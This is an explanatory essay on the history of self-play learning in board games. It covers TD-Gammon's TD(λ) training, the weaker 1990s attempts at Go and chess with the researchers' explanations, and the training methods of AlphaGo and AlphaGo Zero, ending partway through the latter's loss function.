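# What AlphaGo and AlphaZero revealed about the limits of 1990s self-play learning

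## How did programs of the 1990s learn a game by playing themselves?

Self-play learning trains a game-playing program on games in which it chooses the moves for both sides. The programmer supplies the rules and, at the end of each game, the result. The method had its first major success in the early 1990s, when TD-Gammon, a backgammon program by Gerald Tesauro of IBM, came close to the level of the world's best players. Other researchers tried the same approach on Go and chess but produced only weak players. Between 2016 and 2018, a series of DeepMind programs, AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, reached superhuman strength at both games. They also learned from self-play, but with deeper neural networks, tree search and far more computation. Their success reopens the question of whether the earlier attempts failed because the method was flawed or only because they lacked these resources.

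### Value functions and one-ply play

In most games, a program cannot feasibly follow every line of play to the end. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, puts the number of chess positions at about 10⁴⁷. At one nanosecond per position, a program would need some 3 × 10³⁰ years to go through them. The program therefore has to stop early and use a value function, which estimates the expected result of the game from the position it has reached. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the value is the probability of winning.

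The simplest way to use a value function is a one-ply search, where a ply is one move by one player. The program computes the value of the position that would follow each legal move, then plays the move with the highest value. TD-Gammon compared about 20 positions this way for a typical roll of the dice, according to Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Applications and Case Studies*.

A program can pick good moves even when its value function is quite wrong, because only the ranking of the moves matters. *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (Tesauro, 1992) gives an example with two moves whose true chances of winning are 0.846 and 0.840. A network that rates them 0.842 and 0.843 is almost exact but picks the worse move, while one that rates them 0.719 and 0.621 is far off but picks the better move.

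A policy is a rule that gives each legal move a probability of being played. The one-ply player's policy gives probability 1 to the top-rated move and 0 to all the others. TD-Gammon stored a value function rather than a policy, and used that function to work out each move.

Before TD-Gammon, programmers usually worked with strong players to write the value function by hand, as a weighted sum of handcrafted features. These features were facts about a position that people chose and programmed as inputs, such as attacked squares in chess or the strength of a blockade in backgammon. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes this work as extraordinarily difficult and adds that expert opinion kept changing, since backgammon players had dropped many of their firmest beliefs within 20 years. Another method was to train a neural network on expert moves, as Tesauro had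 done with Neurogammon, which won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. A program that learns by self-play does not need an expert to judge any moves.

### The TD(λ) update

Learning from results is difficult because they come late. A normal game of backgammon lasts 50 to 60 plies, and the result alone does not show which of them decided the game. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton set out in 1988, deals with this by adjusting each prediction towards the prediction made later in the same game, and the last one towards the result. The later prediction is used in place of the true answer, which is unknown. The method can therefore make progress only where later predictions are on average better than earlier ones, a condition that Tesauro states and that is not guaranteed to hold.

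The version he used is TD(λ), with the Greek letter lambda. After each ply it changes the weights of the network, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, by

```
Δwₜ = α (Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ) × Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Pₖ     (sum over k = 1, …, t)
```

Here Pₜ is the prediction for the position at time t, say White's probability of winning. The bracket is the error, which is how much the prediction has just moved. The learning rate α is a small constant that keeps each step short. The gradient ∇Pₖ gives, for each weight, how much the prediction at time k would change if that weight rose slightly, so moving the weights along the gradient raises that prediction. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back the correction reaches. The current position gets the full correction, the one before gets λ times as much, and the one before that gets λ² times as much. When the game ends, the result z, 1 or 0,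 replaces Pₜ₊₁.

Suppose that in a very short game the program predicts 0.50 for one position and 0.60 for the next, and White then wins. Let α = 0.1 and, for simplicity, let each position have its own weight, equal to its stored value, so that every gradient is 1.

The first error is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, which raises the first value by 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01, to 0.51, whatever λ is. The second error is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40, which raises the second value by 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04, to 0.64. Unless λ = 0, the second error also raises the first value. With λ = 0.7, it adds 0.1 × 0.40 × 0.7 = 0.028, so the first value ends at 0.538.

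| λ | First position (was 0.50) | Second position (was 0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.510 | 0.640 |
| 0.7 | 0.538 | 0.640 |
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.640 |

With λ = 0, the win does not directly change the value of the first position, but it can affect that value over repeated games. If the same two positions came up again, the first error would be 0.64 − 0.51 = 0.13 instead of 0.10. With λ = 1, the first value moves by a total of 0.05, which is 0.1 × (1 − 0.50), as if the program had compared the first position directly with the final result. Tesauro settled on α = 0.1 and λ = 0.7. Smaller values of λ seemed to work about as well, and larger ones seemed to work worse.

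In a real network, unlike this toy case, all positions share the same weights, so a correction made for one position also shifts the predictions for similar ones, including positions the program has never encountered. Backgammon has roughly 10²⁰ positions, and the method could not work without this sharing. The existing proofs that TD learning settles on the right predictions did not apply to Tesauro's program, because they covered only linear networks learning from a fixed process. His network was nonlinear, and it was also choosing the moves whose outcomes it was learning to predict.

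### TD-Gammon

In backgammon, two players roll dice to race 15 checkers each in opposite directions along a track of 24 points. A player can hit an opposing checker that is alone on a point, sending it back to the start, but cannot land on a point held by two or more. A player who takes all their checkers off the board before the opponent has taken off any wins a "gammon", which counts double.

TD-Gammon's network had three layers. In the first version, the input layer took in 198 numbers that described the raw board. Each of the 24 points had four inputs per colour, three for the cases of one, two and three checkers and a fourth for any surplus, which makes 192. The other six recorded the checkers off the board or waiting to re-enter, and whose turn it was. This encoding contained almost no backgammon strategy, though Sutton and Barto point out that it drew on considerable knowledge of how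 to present information to a neural network. The second layer had between 40 and 80 hidden units in most versions. Each hidden unit computed a weighted sum, s, of all the inputs and converted it to a value between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The output units did the same with the hidden units' values.

The program had four outputs, which estimated the probabilities of an ordinary win and a gammon for each side. If these are p₁ and p₂ for White and p₃ and p₄ for Black, White's expected payoff is p₁ + 2p₂ − p₃ − 2p₄. The program picked White's moves to maximize this payoff and Black's to minimize it.

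The network began with random weights, so at first it played at random. The first games lasted hundreds or thousands of plies, until one side won more or less by accident. Tesauro ran the experiment on the full game mainly as a baseline for more sensible schemes and did not expect much. But within a few thousand games the network was hitting exposed checkers and protecting its own, and after tens of thousands it had picked up subtler ideas.

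The best raw-board network had 40 hidden units and played 200,000 games against itself, which took two weeks on an IBM workstation. Tesauro tested it against Gammontool, a Sun Microsystems program of ordinary commercial standard that beginners beat about 40% of the time and experts about 75%. Before training, the networks won about 1% of games against Gammontool. The trained one won 66.2%, and it tied exactly with Neurogammon over 10,000 games. An identical network trained on more than 15,000 positions marked with an expert's choice won only 59.4% against Gammontool. A match of 10,000 games measures the winning rate to within about a percentage point. The results contradicted a common belief in the field that a program needed handcrafted features to play well. During training, some of the hidden units had become something like features themselves. One tracked the state of the race, and another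 tracked the prospects of an attack.

Tesauro then gave the network Neurogammon's handcrafted features as extra inputs and trained it by self-play as before. A conference paper with the same title, *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, describes a network with 80 hidden units and over 25,000 weights, trained on more than 300,000 games, which took over a month of computing. The new network won nearly 60% of its games against Neurogammon. Bill Robertie, a two-time world champion, won 18 games to its 13 in an all-day match.

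This became TD-Gammon 1.0, and all later versions kept the features. So the program that came close to the world's best players was not a pure self-play learner in the way AlphaZero later was. The pure version stopped at what Tesauro rates as a strong intermediate level.

| Version | Inputs | Hidden units | Training games | Lookahead in play | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw-board network | board only | 40 | 200,000 | 1 ply | level with Neurogammon |
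| 1.0 | board and features | 80 | 300,000 | 1 ply | lost 13 points in 51 games to Robertie, Paul Magriel and Malcolm Davis |
| 2.0 | board and features | 40 | 800,000 | 2 ply | lost 7 points in 38 games to various top players |
| 2.1 | board and features | 80 | 1,500,000 | 2 ply | lost 1 point in 40 games to Robertie |

TD-Gammon 2.0 added a 2-ply search. The program first ranked its moves in the usual way and kept the best four or five. For each of these, it considered the opponent's possible dice rolls, assumed the opponent would make the reply that looked best for them, and averaged the values over the rolls. Sutton and Barto stress that the search affected only the choice of moves in actual play and left the learning procedure unchanged.

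Version 1.0 lost about 0.25 points per game, version 2.0 about 0.18 and version 2.1 about 0.03. A few dozen games decided partly by dice are thin evidence of improvement, though, and the opponents varied. The matches also can't separate the effect of the search from that of the extra training, because both arrived with version 2.0. Robertie estimated that version 1.0 was 0.2 to 0.25 points a game behind world-class players, compared with a loss of 0.66 for the best earlier commercial program, and that version 2.1 was within a few hundredths of a point of the best humans. But he had played in both matches and based the second estimate on his own 40 games, so his estimates are not independent of the scores. Kit Woolsey, another leading player, gave an independent opinion after analysing dozens of the program's games and checking all the difficult moves by computer. He thought its positional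 judgement was far better than his own and saw weaknesses only in technical positions that a human can calculate. Players changed their openings because of the program's analysis. For three decades nearly all experts had answered certain first rolls by exposing a checker in the hope of gaining a strong point, but Tesauro reports that this play had almost vanished from tournaments by 1995.

A later version, 3.0, searched three plies deep and won a 20-game session against a human expert by 6 points. According to the abstract of *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002), the network's judgement without lookahead rivals that of human experts, and shallow lookahead takes it past the best of them. By then other programmers had repeated the success in backgammon. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey of the field by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, found nothing close to it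 in other games, though researchers had tried games including Go and chess.

### Chess and Go for the non-player

Chess and Go are deterministic. They have no dice, so a given move in a given position always leads to the same next position. The branching factor, which is the average number of legal moves in a position, is about 35 for chess and 250 for Go, according to Plaat. Looking four plies ahead therefore means considering about 1.5 million lines in chess and nearly 4 billion in Go. Chess programs reduce the number of lines with alpha-beta search, which assumes best play by both sides and skips lines that cannot change the choice of move.

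Players of both games measure strength in Elo ratings, where only the difference between ratings has meaning. A player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available game points, which is about 76% for a 200-point lead and about 91% for a 400-point lead.

The games also differ in how easily a program can roughly estimate who is winning. In chess, each side has pieces of unequal power and tries to trap the enemy king. A player who is a queen ahead will usually win, so a program can get a crude but useful value function by adding up the pieces, counting a queen as nine pawns and a rook as five. Lookahead corrects many of its mistakes, such as counting a piece that is about to be lost.

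In Go, players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround more territory than the opponent. Stones never move once placed, and strong players seldom capture many, so both sides have nearly the same number on the board for most of the game, and counting them is almost no help in judging who is ahead. The result depends on which areas each side will end up holding, and that depends on whether whole groups of stones will survive, often a hundred plies later. According to Plaat, nobody found a rule of thumb for territory that was quick enough to use during play, and Go programs built like chess programs stayed at amateur level.

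## What happened when the method was tried on Go and chess, and what did its authors blame?

### Go on a small board

In 1994, Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski of the Salk Institute described the closest copy of TD-Gammon for Go in *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*. They tested it on a 9 × 9 board, the size on which beginners learn the game. Their first network had 82 inputs (one for each of the 81 points and one constant), 40 hidden units and one output. A black stone counted as +1, a white stone as −1 and an empty point as 0. The output predicted the final margin in points instead of the chance of winning. Like the raw-board version of TD-Gammon, the network used no handcrafted features and chose the moves for both sides with a one-ply search.

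Go has no dice, so a program that always plays its top-rated move will repeat the same game until its weights change. The researchers therefore used Gibbs sampling to make the program pick its moves partly at random. The probability of each move was proportional to e^(βv), where v is the predicted value of the position it leads to and β sets how strongly the program favours the moves it rates highly. If the program is choosing between two moves with predicted margins of 3 points and 1 point, they are equally likely when β = 0. It plays the better-rated one 88% of the time when β = 1 and 99.8% of the time when β = 3. The researchers raised β gradually, so that play went from random to nearly always the top choice.

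The Go network learned, but it needed 659,000 games to narrowly beat Wally, a weak public-domain program. Tesauro's best raw-board network had reached a strong intermediate level at backgammon after 200,000 games. In *Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains*, a thesis on TD learning in chess and the Japanese game shogi, Smith (2000) judged the Go network no stronger than a weak human beginner.

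In *Learning to Evaluate Go Positions via Temporal Difference Methods* (2001), a longer account of the work, the three researchers suggested why learning had been so slow. Each hidden unit had a separate weight for every point on the board, so the network had no built-in information about which points were neighbours. The learning signal was also poor, because one number for the whole board does not show which areas went well. Finally, they thought Go was so much more complex than backgammon that the network might need to see more competent play to make progress in a reasonable time.

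### The redesigned Go network

Their second design addressed the first two problems. It used convolution, which scans the same grid of weights across the whole board, so a pattern learned in one place counted everywhere. But the edge of a Go board affects play, so they also gave each unit its own adjustable constant and made some of the grids wide enough to pick up edge effects. They built in colour symmetry as well. If every stone changes colour and the turn passes to the other player, the network's outputs keep their size and change sign, so whatever it learned about Black's stones also applied to White's.

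The larger change was in what the network predicted. Go stones mostly stay where players put them, so the final board shows who won each point. The new network had 81 outputs, one for each point, and learned from 81 results per game. It had fewer than 500 weights, compared with about 3,300 in the plain network.

The researchers also tried to build in the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change a Go position's value. This helped the network in play but slowed its learning, for reasons they could not find, so they trained without it.

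They then looked for better opponents. A few thousand games of random moves gave the networks a useful start. Next they used Wally, mixing in random moves that they phased out as the network improved. They also used a commercial program, The Many Faces of Go, but to play it they had to connect a spare PC by cable and have their system imitate a remote player on a modem.

| Network | Training opponent | Games | Result |
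|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, one output | itself | 659,000 | edged past Wally |
| Convolutional, one output per point | itself | 3,000 | edged past Wally |
| Convolutional, one output per point | diluted Wally for 2,000 games, then Many Faces for 1,000 | 3,000 | reliably beat Many Faces at a low level |

The first two rows give the most informative comparison in the paper. Both networks learned by self-play and ended up slightly better than Wally, but the redesigned one needed about 220 times fewer games, which more computation cannot explain. Schraudolph and colleagues changed several things at once and did not report how much each contributed, so the result does not separate the effect of convolution from that of the richer learning signal.

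Better opponents also helped, though not as much. The network that played Wally at first learned about as fast as the one that played itself, then pulled ahead. After about 2,000 games it began to specialise in beating Wally and got worse against Many Faces, so the researchers changed its opponent. In their 2001 account, they add that the self-play network also got worse against Many Faces at that stage.

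Beating Many Faces was a modest achievement, because the researchers had set it to level 2 or 3 out of 20, which essentially turned off its deep lookahead. They considered this a fair test of judgement, since their own program looked only one ply ahead, but the win is little evidence of how their network would have done against Many Faces at full strength. They thought their networks played the opening better than the later stages, where exact calculation matters more.

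The researchers checked that weights from the 9 × 9 board were a suitable starting point for training on the full 19 × 19 board, but computing limits ruled out thorough training there. The full board has 361 points instead of 81, so a one-ply search must compare about four and a half times as many moves, each on a board four and a half times as large. If games also last four and a half times as long, each one takes nearly 90 times the work without shortcuts. Schraudolph did use shortcuts, but he told Jay Scott, who reviewed game-learning programs on his website, that the networks were still too slow for the full game. According to Scott's review, *Nici Schraudolph's go networks* (2000), the group had plenty of ideas for improvements but shelved the project for lack of time.

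### NeuroChess

By the mid-1990s, two researchers had built chess systems much like TD-Gammon. Johannes Schäfer's handled certain endgames, and Michael Gherrity's played whole games. Neither played as well as GNU-Chess, a freely available program that researchers often used as a benchmark. Thrun's 1995 paper *Learning To Play the Game of Chess* described NeuroChess, which relied much more on human knowledge.

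Thrun gave NeuroChess 175 handcrafted features of each position, supplied by the computer-chess researcher Hans Berliner, instead of the raw board. He argued that a small change on the board can change a position's value enormously, whereas neural networks are best at functions that change smoothly. He trained a value function on these features by TD learning with λ = 0. The target for the last position was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. For every earlier position, it was 0.98 times the value two plies later. The factor of 0.98 makes distant results count for less, so a position 40 full moves before a win has a target of about 0.45 if all the later values are right. When Thrun left the factor out, learning failed completely.

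Thrun also had to keep the network from settling on a trivial solution. A value function that gives 0 to every position satisfies the rule everywhere except at the end of the game, where the target is the actual result. He therefore multiplied the learning rate for final positions by 20.

The unusual part of NeuroChess was a second network, the chess model, which Thrun trained beforehand on 120,000 expert games. It took the 175 features of a position and predicted what they would be two plies later. Thrun used the example of a knight fork, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once. The king has to move, and the knight takes the queen. A program that learns only from results has to go through many forks before it finds out that the queen's position mattered and the number of weak pawns did not. The chess model can supply this information from a single example, through the slope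 of the value function, which is how much the value changes when a feature changes slightly:

```
slope of target now ≈ 0.98 × (slope of value two plies later)
                           × (slope of the model's prediction)
```

Suppose keeping the queen adds 0.3 to the value two plies later and, according to the model, a fork now reduces the "queen present" feature by 0.8. The fork should then change the value now by about 0.98 × 0.3 × (−0.8), or −0.24. NeuroChess trained its value function to match both the target values and these slopes.

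Thrun ran the experiments for 2 days to 2 weeks on 1 to 20 workstations, and measured progress in games against GNU-Chess. NeuroChess used GNU-Chess's search, so at equal depth the two programs differed mainly in how they evaluated positions. The table shows how many games NeuroChess won with and without the chess model, always searching two plies deep.

| Games | GNU-Chess at depth 2: with model | without model | GNU-Chess at depth 4: with model | without model |
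|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13 | 35 | 0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 85 | 73 | 1 | 2 |
| 1,500 | 135 | 130 | 3 | 3 |
| 2,000 | 215 | 190 | 8 | 3 |
| 2,400 | 316 | 239 | 11 | 3 |

At equal depth, NeuroChess won 316 of 2,400 games, or 13%. If it lost all the others, it was about 330 Elo points weaker than GNU-Chess, and any draws would make the gap smaller. When GNU-Chess searched to depth 4, NeuroChess won 11 games. It is somewhat unclear which inputs produced these figures, because Thrun writes in the caption that both versions used GNU-Chess's original features, not the 175 he describes elsewhere in the paper.

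The depth-4 games are probably a fairer comparison. Thrun reported that a large neural network took about a hundred times as long to evaluate a position as an optimized linear function like GNU-Chess's. At its best, alpha-beta search reduces the effective branching factor of chess from 35 to the square root of 35, or about 6. GNU-Chess could therefore use the time saved on evaluation to search up to about two and a half plies deeper.

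The figures also suggest that NeuroChess was still improving. If they are running totals, as they appear to be, the version with the chess model won 101 of its last 400 games at equal depth, or 25%. In his review *NeuroChess* (2000), Scott reports an email from Thrun saying that progress was "rather steep" when Thrun stopped the experiments.

NeuroChess played very unevenly. It had learned to protect its pieces, trade them and guard its king. But it gave away a knight for no apparent reason in a game that Thrun printed as typical, and it often failed to win short endgames in which it was ahead. Its openings were very poor. In the same game it brought its queen to the centre of the board within three moves, where the opponent could attack it. Thrun traced this to the database of expert games. Grandmasters move the queen to the centre only when it is safe there, so a queen in the centre was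 associated with winning in those games, and NeuroChess learned that the centre was a good place for a queen.

### How little self-play there was

Neither of the best results came from pure self-play. The strongest Go network had trained against other programs. NeuroChess started each training game with a random number of moves from a grandmaster game and then played itself to the end. In the run that produced the typical game, about 90% of the training positions came from expert play. Thrun considered this mixture essential for learning a good value function in a reasonable time. According to Scott, who had read part of a draft of Thrun's thesis, learning from self-play alone had failed.

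Both papers object to self-play mainly because it is slow. Schraudolph and colleagues called it "rather cumbersome", partly because the program had to evaluate every legal move before each turn, and partly because an untrained network learns slowly against an equally untrained opponent. Having to evaluate moves was a bigger problem in chess. The false lesson about the queen disappeared when Thrun increased the share of self-play, but training then took drastically longer, "since self-play requires search", whereas the moves in recorded grandmaster games are already chosen.

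Backgammon had avoided most of this computation. Tesauro had picked the game partly because earlier programs had shown that a value function could capture much of its complexity without deep lookahead. Smith thought it inconceivable that a program could succeed at chess without search, because the game is so tactically complex. For example, a chess value function cannot sensibly evaluate a position halfway through an exchange of pieces. Thrun's program searched further in such positions and left them out of its training.

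As a result, neither group gave its better design a run of pure self-play on the scale of TD-Gammon's. The redesigned Go network played itself for 3,000 games. The results for NeuroChess stop at 2,400 games, and most of the positions in those games probably came from experts. Only the plain Go network had a long run, playing 659,000 games, more than three times as many as the raw-board backgammon network. But its designers considered it badly suited to Go, and they ran it on a small board. Its slow progress is therefore much stronger evidence against that network than against self-play learning in general.

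### Tesauro's explanations

In 1995 Tesauro tried to explain why the method had worked so well in backgammon, and used the answer to guess what would happen in other games. He called the early results of the Go and chess groups encouraging.

Tesauro gave the dice most of the credit for TD-Gammon's success. They keep pushing the game into new positions, so even a program that always plays the move it rates highest sees a wide range of them. Without dice, he warned, a program might stay within a narrow set of positions and develop a "horrible strategy" that looks fine only when it plays itself. The dice also help games to end, so even two random players eventually produce a result to learn from, whereas in a game without dice they might repeat the same cycle of moves forever. Kaelbling and colleagues explained the success in much the same way, and were surprised that TD-Gammon had needed no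 deliberate exploration.

Randomness can be added to games without dice. Tesauro proposed starting from random positions or choosing moves by probability, and the Go researchers had already done the latter. Their plain network still learned very slowly, so a lack of exploration cannot fully explain the difficulty. Tesauro also cites Jean-François Isabelle, who used TD learning and self-play, with added randomness, to train a network on Othello, which has no dice. His best network convincingly beat a conventional program of intermediate to advanced standard. Endless games are hardly a danger in Go, because its rules forbid moves that recreate an earlier position.

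Tesauro also claimed that dice make the value function smooth. In backgammon, a small change in the position usually makes a small change in the chance of winning. In chess, perfect play from any position leads to a win, a loss or a draw, and moving one pawn by one square can change that result. A function with such jumps is presumably harder to learn. Thrun's remark about small changes on a chessboard supports this. But the contrast is weaker for a network that learns from self-play, because it estimates the result of its own play rather than of perfect play. If that play is fallible and partly random, the value it estimates is a probability in chess as well.

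The last of these claims was about the order in which the network learned. TD-Gammon first learned ideas that a linear function can express, such as "an exposed checker is bad". In a linear function, each input adds a fixed amount to the value, regardless of the rest of the board. A network that knew only such linear ideas already played better than a typical human beginner, which gave it a good base for learning the exceptions. Tesauro guessed that chess and Go would offer no such base, since the value of a piece depends more on the pieces around it, and that a linear function of the raw board might play much worse than a beginner.

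This guess seems too pessimistic for chess, at least for a program that searches, because counting material is a linear function of the raw board. It is more plausible for Go, where counting stones is little help. Even so, the redesigned Go network did learn a linear relationship. Its direct weights from the board to the outputs were negative for the point under a stone and positive for the points around it. In Go, a player who places a stone gives up that point of territory but helps to secure the points nearby.

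All these explanations came after the results were known. In 1992 Tesauro presumed that the dice made backgammon harder to learn than games without them, because they add noise to the results. Three years later he counted the dice among the main reasons for his success. He may well have been right the second time, but his reversal is a reason to treat the explanations as hypotheses.

### A rival explanation

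Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair of Brandeis University argued in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?* that TD learning had not been essential. They trained a backgammon network of 3,980 weights by a much cruder method than TD learning. They added random noise to the weights to create a challenger, then played a few games between the two versions. If the challenger won enough of them, they moved the original's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's. After 100,000 rounds, the network won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. Their best network won 45%.

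They attributed the result to backgammon itself, but concluded that its dice alone could not explain it. They wrote that others had added randomness to games without dice, generally with little success. Backgammon differs in that a lucky roll can reverse the game until very late, and no game can end in a draw. In chess, a program that plays itself can settle into what they called a "mediocre stable state", where both sides draw every game and neither learns any more. They thought that the constant reversals in backgammon kept breaking up such states.

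In *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (1998), Tesauro answered that their networks were much weaker than his. He tested a 1992 network with the same number of hidden units, and it won nearly 56% of its games against Pubeval. He estimated the difference at 400 to 550 points on the rating scale for human backgammon players, where about 400 points separate an average player from a world-class one. When he repeated their experiment, his best score was 41%, and the weights stayed so small that the network behaved like a linear function. He therefore suspected that the cruder method learned only simple concepts.

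Tesauro's figures weaken the claim that TD learning was inessential, but not the point about backgammon. A game in which random changes to nearly 4,000 weights produce a decent player is unusually forgiving, so success there was weak grounds for expecting the same in Go or chess.

### Thrun's obstacles

Thrun named two fundamental problems and a practical one. The first was limited training time. He expected a program to need an enormous amount of training to play excellent chess, especially if it learned only from the results of games.

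Thrun also thought that each step of TD learning loses information. Different positions can have the same features, and the network cannot give an arbitrary value to every combination of features. Because each value is copied from a later one, errors accumulate backward from the end of the game, and he doubted that such a method would ever produce good openings.

Other results count against this last conclusion. The Go networks seemed to play best in the opening. Tesauro had noticed something similar in his raw-board network, which played well early in the game and rather poorly in the final race. He concluded that the network's design and inputs mattered more than the distance from the result. NeuroChess also played bad openings partly because it had learned a misleading lesson about queens from grandmaster games.

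Thrun's practical problem was that his neural network was slow. A chess program can use its time to look further ahead or to judge each position more carefully, and NeuroChess spent most of its time judging positions. Thrun hoped that special chips for neural networks would fix this "critical shortcoming".

### Quantity or kind

Some explanations from the time imply that the same method would have overcome the obstacle with more games, faster machines or a larger network, while others imply that the method itself had to change. Most of them suggest a test.

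| Claim | Made by | Type | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training was too short | Thrun | quantity | train the same program for much longer |
| Neural networks evaluate positions too slowly | Thrun | quantity | run the same program on faster chips |
| Choosing moves makes self-play too expensive | Schraudolph and colleagues | quantity | train the same network on the full board with more computing power |
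| Features and networks lose information | Thrun | both | use the raw board, then enlarge the network |
| A fully connected network with one output suits Go badly | Schraudolph and colleagues | kind | change the layout and the outputs separately |
| Without dice, self-play explores too little | Tesauro | kind | vary the randomness in a game without dice |
| Without dice, the value function is too rough | Tesauro | kind | see whether larger networks can still learn it |
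| Simple linear concepts give no useful start | Tesauro | kind | measure the play of a network with no hidden units |
| Backgammon's reversals keep self-play from stagnating | Pollack and Blair | kind | look for stagnation in long self-play runs of other games |

Some of these causes are hard to separate. Missing features are a design fault, but a network that can't tell positions apart may only be too small. Size may also be the only obstacle to learning a rough value function, which Tesauro called harder but not impossible. How much slow evaluation matters depends on how a program uses its time, since a method that needed fewer evaluations per move would help as much as a faster chip.

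The researchers who built the Go and chess programs mostly blamed limited resources, such as computing power, although the largest gain either group measured came from a better design. They could do little about computing power, so both groups used human games or existing programs to compensate.

In their 1996 survey, Kaelbling and colleagues cited both programs but found no match for TD-Gammon, and they called it an open question whether and how anyone could repeat its success in other domains. They concluded more broadly that very few learning techniques scaled well to large problems, and that to solve highly complex ones "we must give up *tabula rasa* learning techniques", which start with no knowledge of the task. They recommended guiding the program instead, for example by rewarding partial progress, letting it imitate an expert or splitting the problem into smaller ones. They based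 this advice largely on robots and industrial machines, because they believed that a robot learning without built-in knowledge would have achieved nothing worthwhile in its working life.

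## What did AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero do differently, and how well did they play?

DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google, at first did much as Kaelbling and colleagues had advised. The original AlphaGo imitated human experts before it played itself, and its designers split the problem of playing Go into smaller ones. Over the next two years, DeepMind removed the human help. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, and AlphaZero learned chess and shogi in nearly the same way.

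### AlphaGo

Silver, Huang and colleagues trained AlphaGo in three stages (*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, 2016). They first trained a policy network to predict the moves that strong players chose, using 28.4 million positions from games on an internet server. The best version predicted the human's move in 57% of new positions, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program. The network's inputs included handcrafted features, such as how many stones a move would capture.

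In the second stage, a copy of this network played about 1.3 million games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Updates made the moves it had played more probable after a win and less probable after a loss. The opponents were varied to stop it from adapting too closely to one of them, as Schraudolph's network had done with Wally. The refined network beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

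The third stage produced a value network. The researchers first trained it to predict the winner from every position in the human games. The network memorized the games, because a game of 200 moves gives 200 positions that share one result, and each position differs from the last by one stone. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones.

To fix this, the researchers took only one position from each game. The 160,000 human games would have supplied far too few, so they generated 30 million games by self-play. In each one, the human-imitating network played up to a randomly chosen point, the program made one random legal move, and the refined network played both sides to the end. The researchers added the position after the random move to the data, along with the game's final result. The errors were now 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on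 new ones, so the memorizing had almost stopped.

During a game, AlphaGo chose moves using Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible continuations through repeated simulations and spends more of them on promising moves. The policy network guided which moves the search tried. To evaluate a position at the edge of the tree, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, in which a fast but much cruder policy played the game out to the end.

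The human-imitating policy worked better in this search than the one refined by self-play, even though it was the weaker player. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because humans choose a wider range of promising moves, while the refined network concentrated on a single best one. So self-play helped the finished program mainly through the value network, and the choice of which moves to consider still came from imitating people. The value network couldn't yet replace rollouts. In a tournament at 5 seconds a move, AlphaGo had an Elo rating of 2,890 with both, 2,416 with rollouts alone and 2,177 with the value network alone. The best rival program, Crazy Stone, had a rating of 1,929.

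AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. In October 2015, a version running on many machines beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in formal games where each player had an hour plus extra time. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. Fan Hui won two of five informal games played at a faster pace.

A stronger version then played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in Seoul in March 2016. Each side had two hours plus three extra periods of 60 seconds, and AlphaGo won 4–1. For this version, DeepMind enlarged the networks and changed the value network's training data to fast games that the full program, including its search, played against itself. It repeated this process several times, using games from each stronger program to train the next.

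According to Plaat, experts had expected grandmaster-level play to be at least ten years away. Most had considered neural networks too slow and too inaccurate for games. Thrun made the same complaint about his own program in 1995.

### One cycle of AlphaGo Zero

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, introduced AlphaGo Zero in 2017. The program started from random weights and trained without human games. It used no rollouts or handcrafted features. Its input was the current board position and the previous seven, plus whose turn it was. It needed the history because Go forbids some repetitions. A single network with two outputs replaced the separate policy and value networks. One output, p, gives each move a probability. The other, v, predicts the result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

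The largest change was to use the search during training as well as in play. Training repeated the following steps, which ran in parallel:

1. **Search at every move.** The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds, and counts how many of them tried each move. The shares are the search probabilities, π.
2. **Record the game.** When the game ends, the program stores every position together with its search probabilities and the result, z. This is +1 if the player to move in that position went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
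3. **Train the network.** Training draws batches of 2,048 positions at random from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the weights so that p moves towards π and v towards z.
4. **Replace the player.** After every 1,000 batches, the new network plays 400 games against the current best. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over and generates the next games.

The 55% threshold makes it unlikely that a new network will be selected by luck alone. One exactly as strong as the old network would pass only about 2% of the time.

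The search usually picks much better moves than the network would alone. Silver and colleagues therefore call it a policy improvement operator, a procedure that takes a policy and returns a stronger one. The network learns to imitate the stronger policy, and the next search uses the improved network. The program still learns by imitation, as AlphaGo did from human moves, but it now generates the examples itself.

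### The combined loss

The loss is the number that training tries to make small. For one position it is

```
l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²     (sum over all moves a)
```

The term (z − v)² is the squared error of the predicted result. The middle term, the cross-entropy, measures how far the network's probabilities p are from the search probabilities π. For a given π, it is smallest when p equals π. In the last term, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights. This term penalizes large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorize its data. The constant c = 0.0001 keeps the penalty small.

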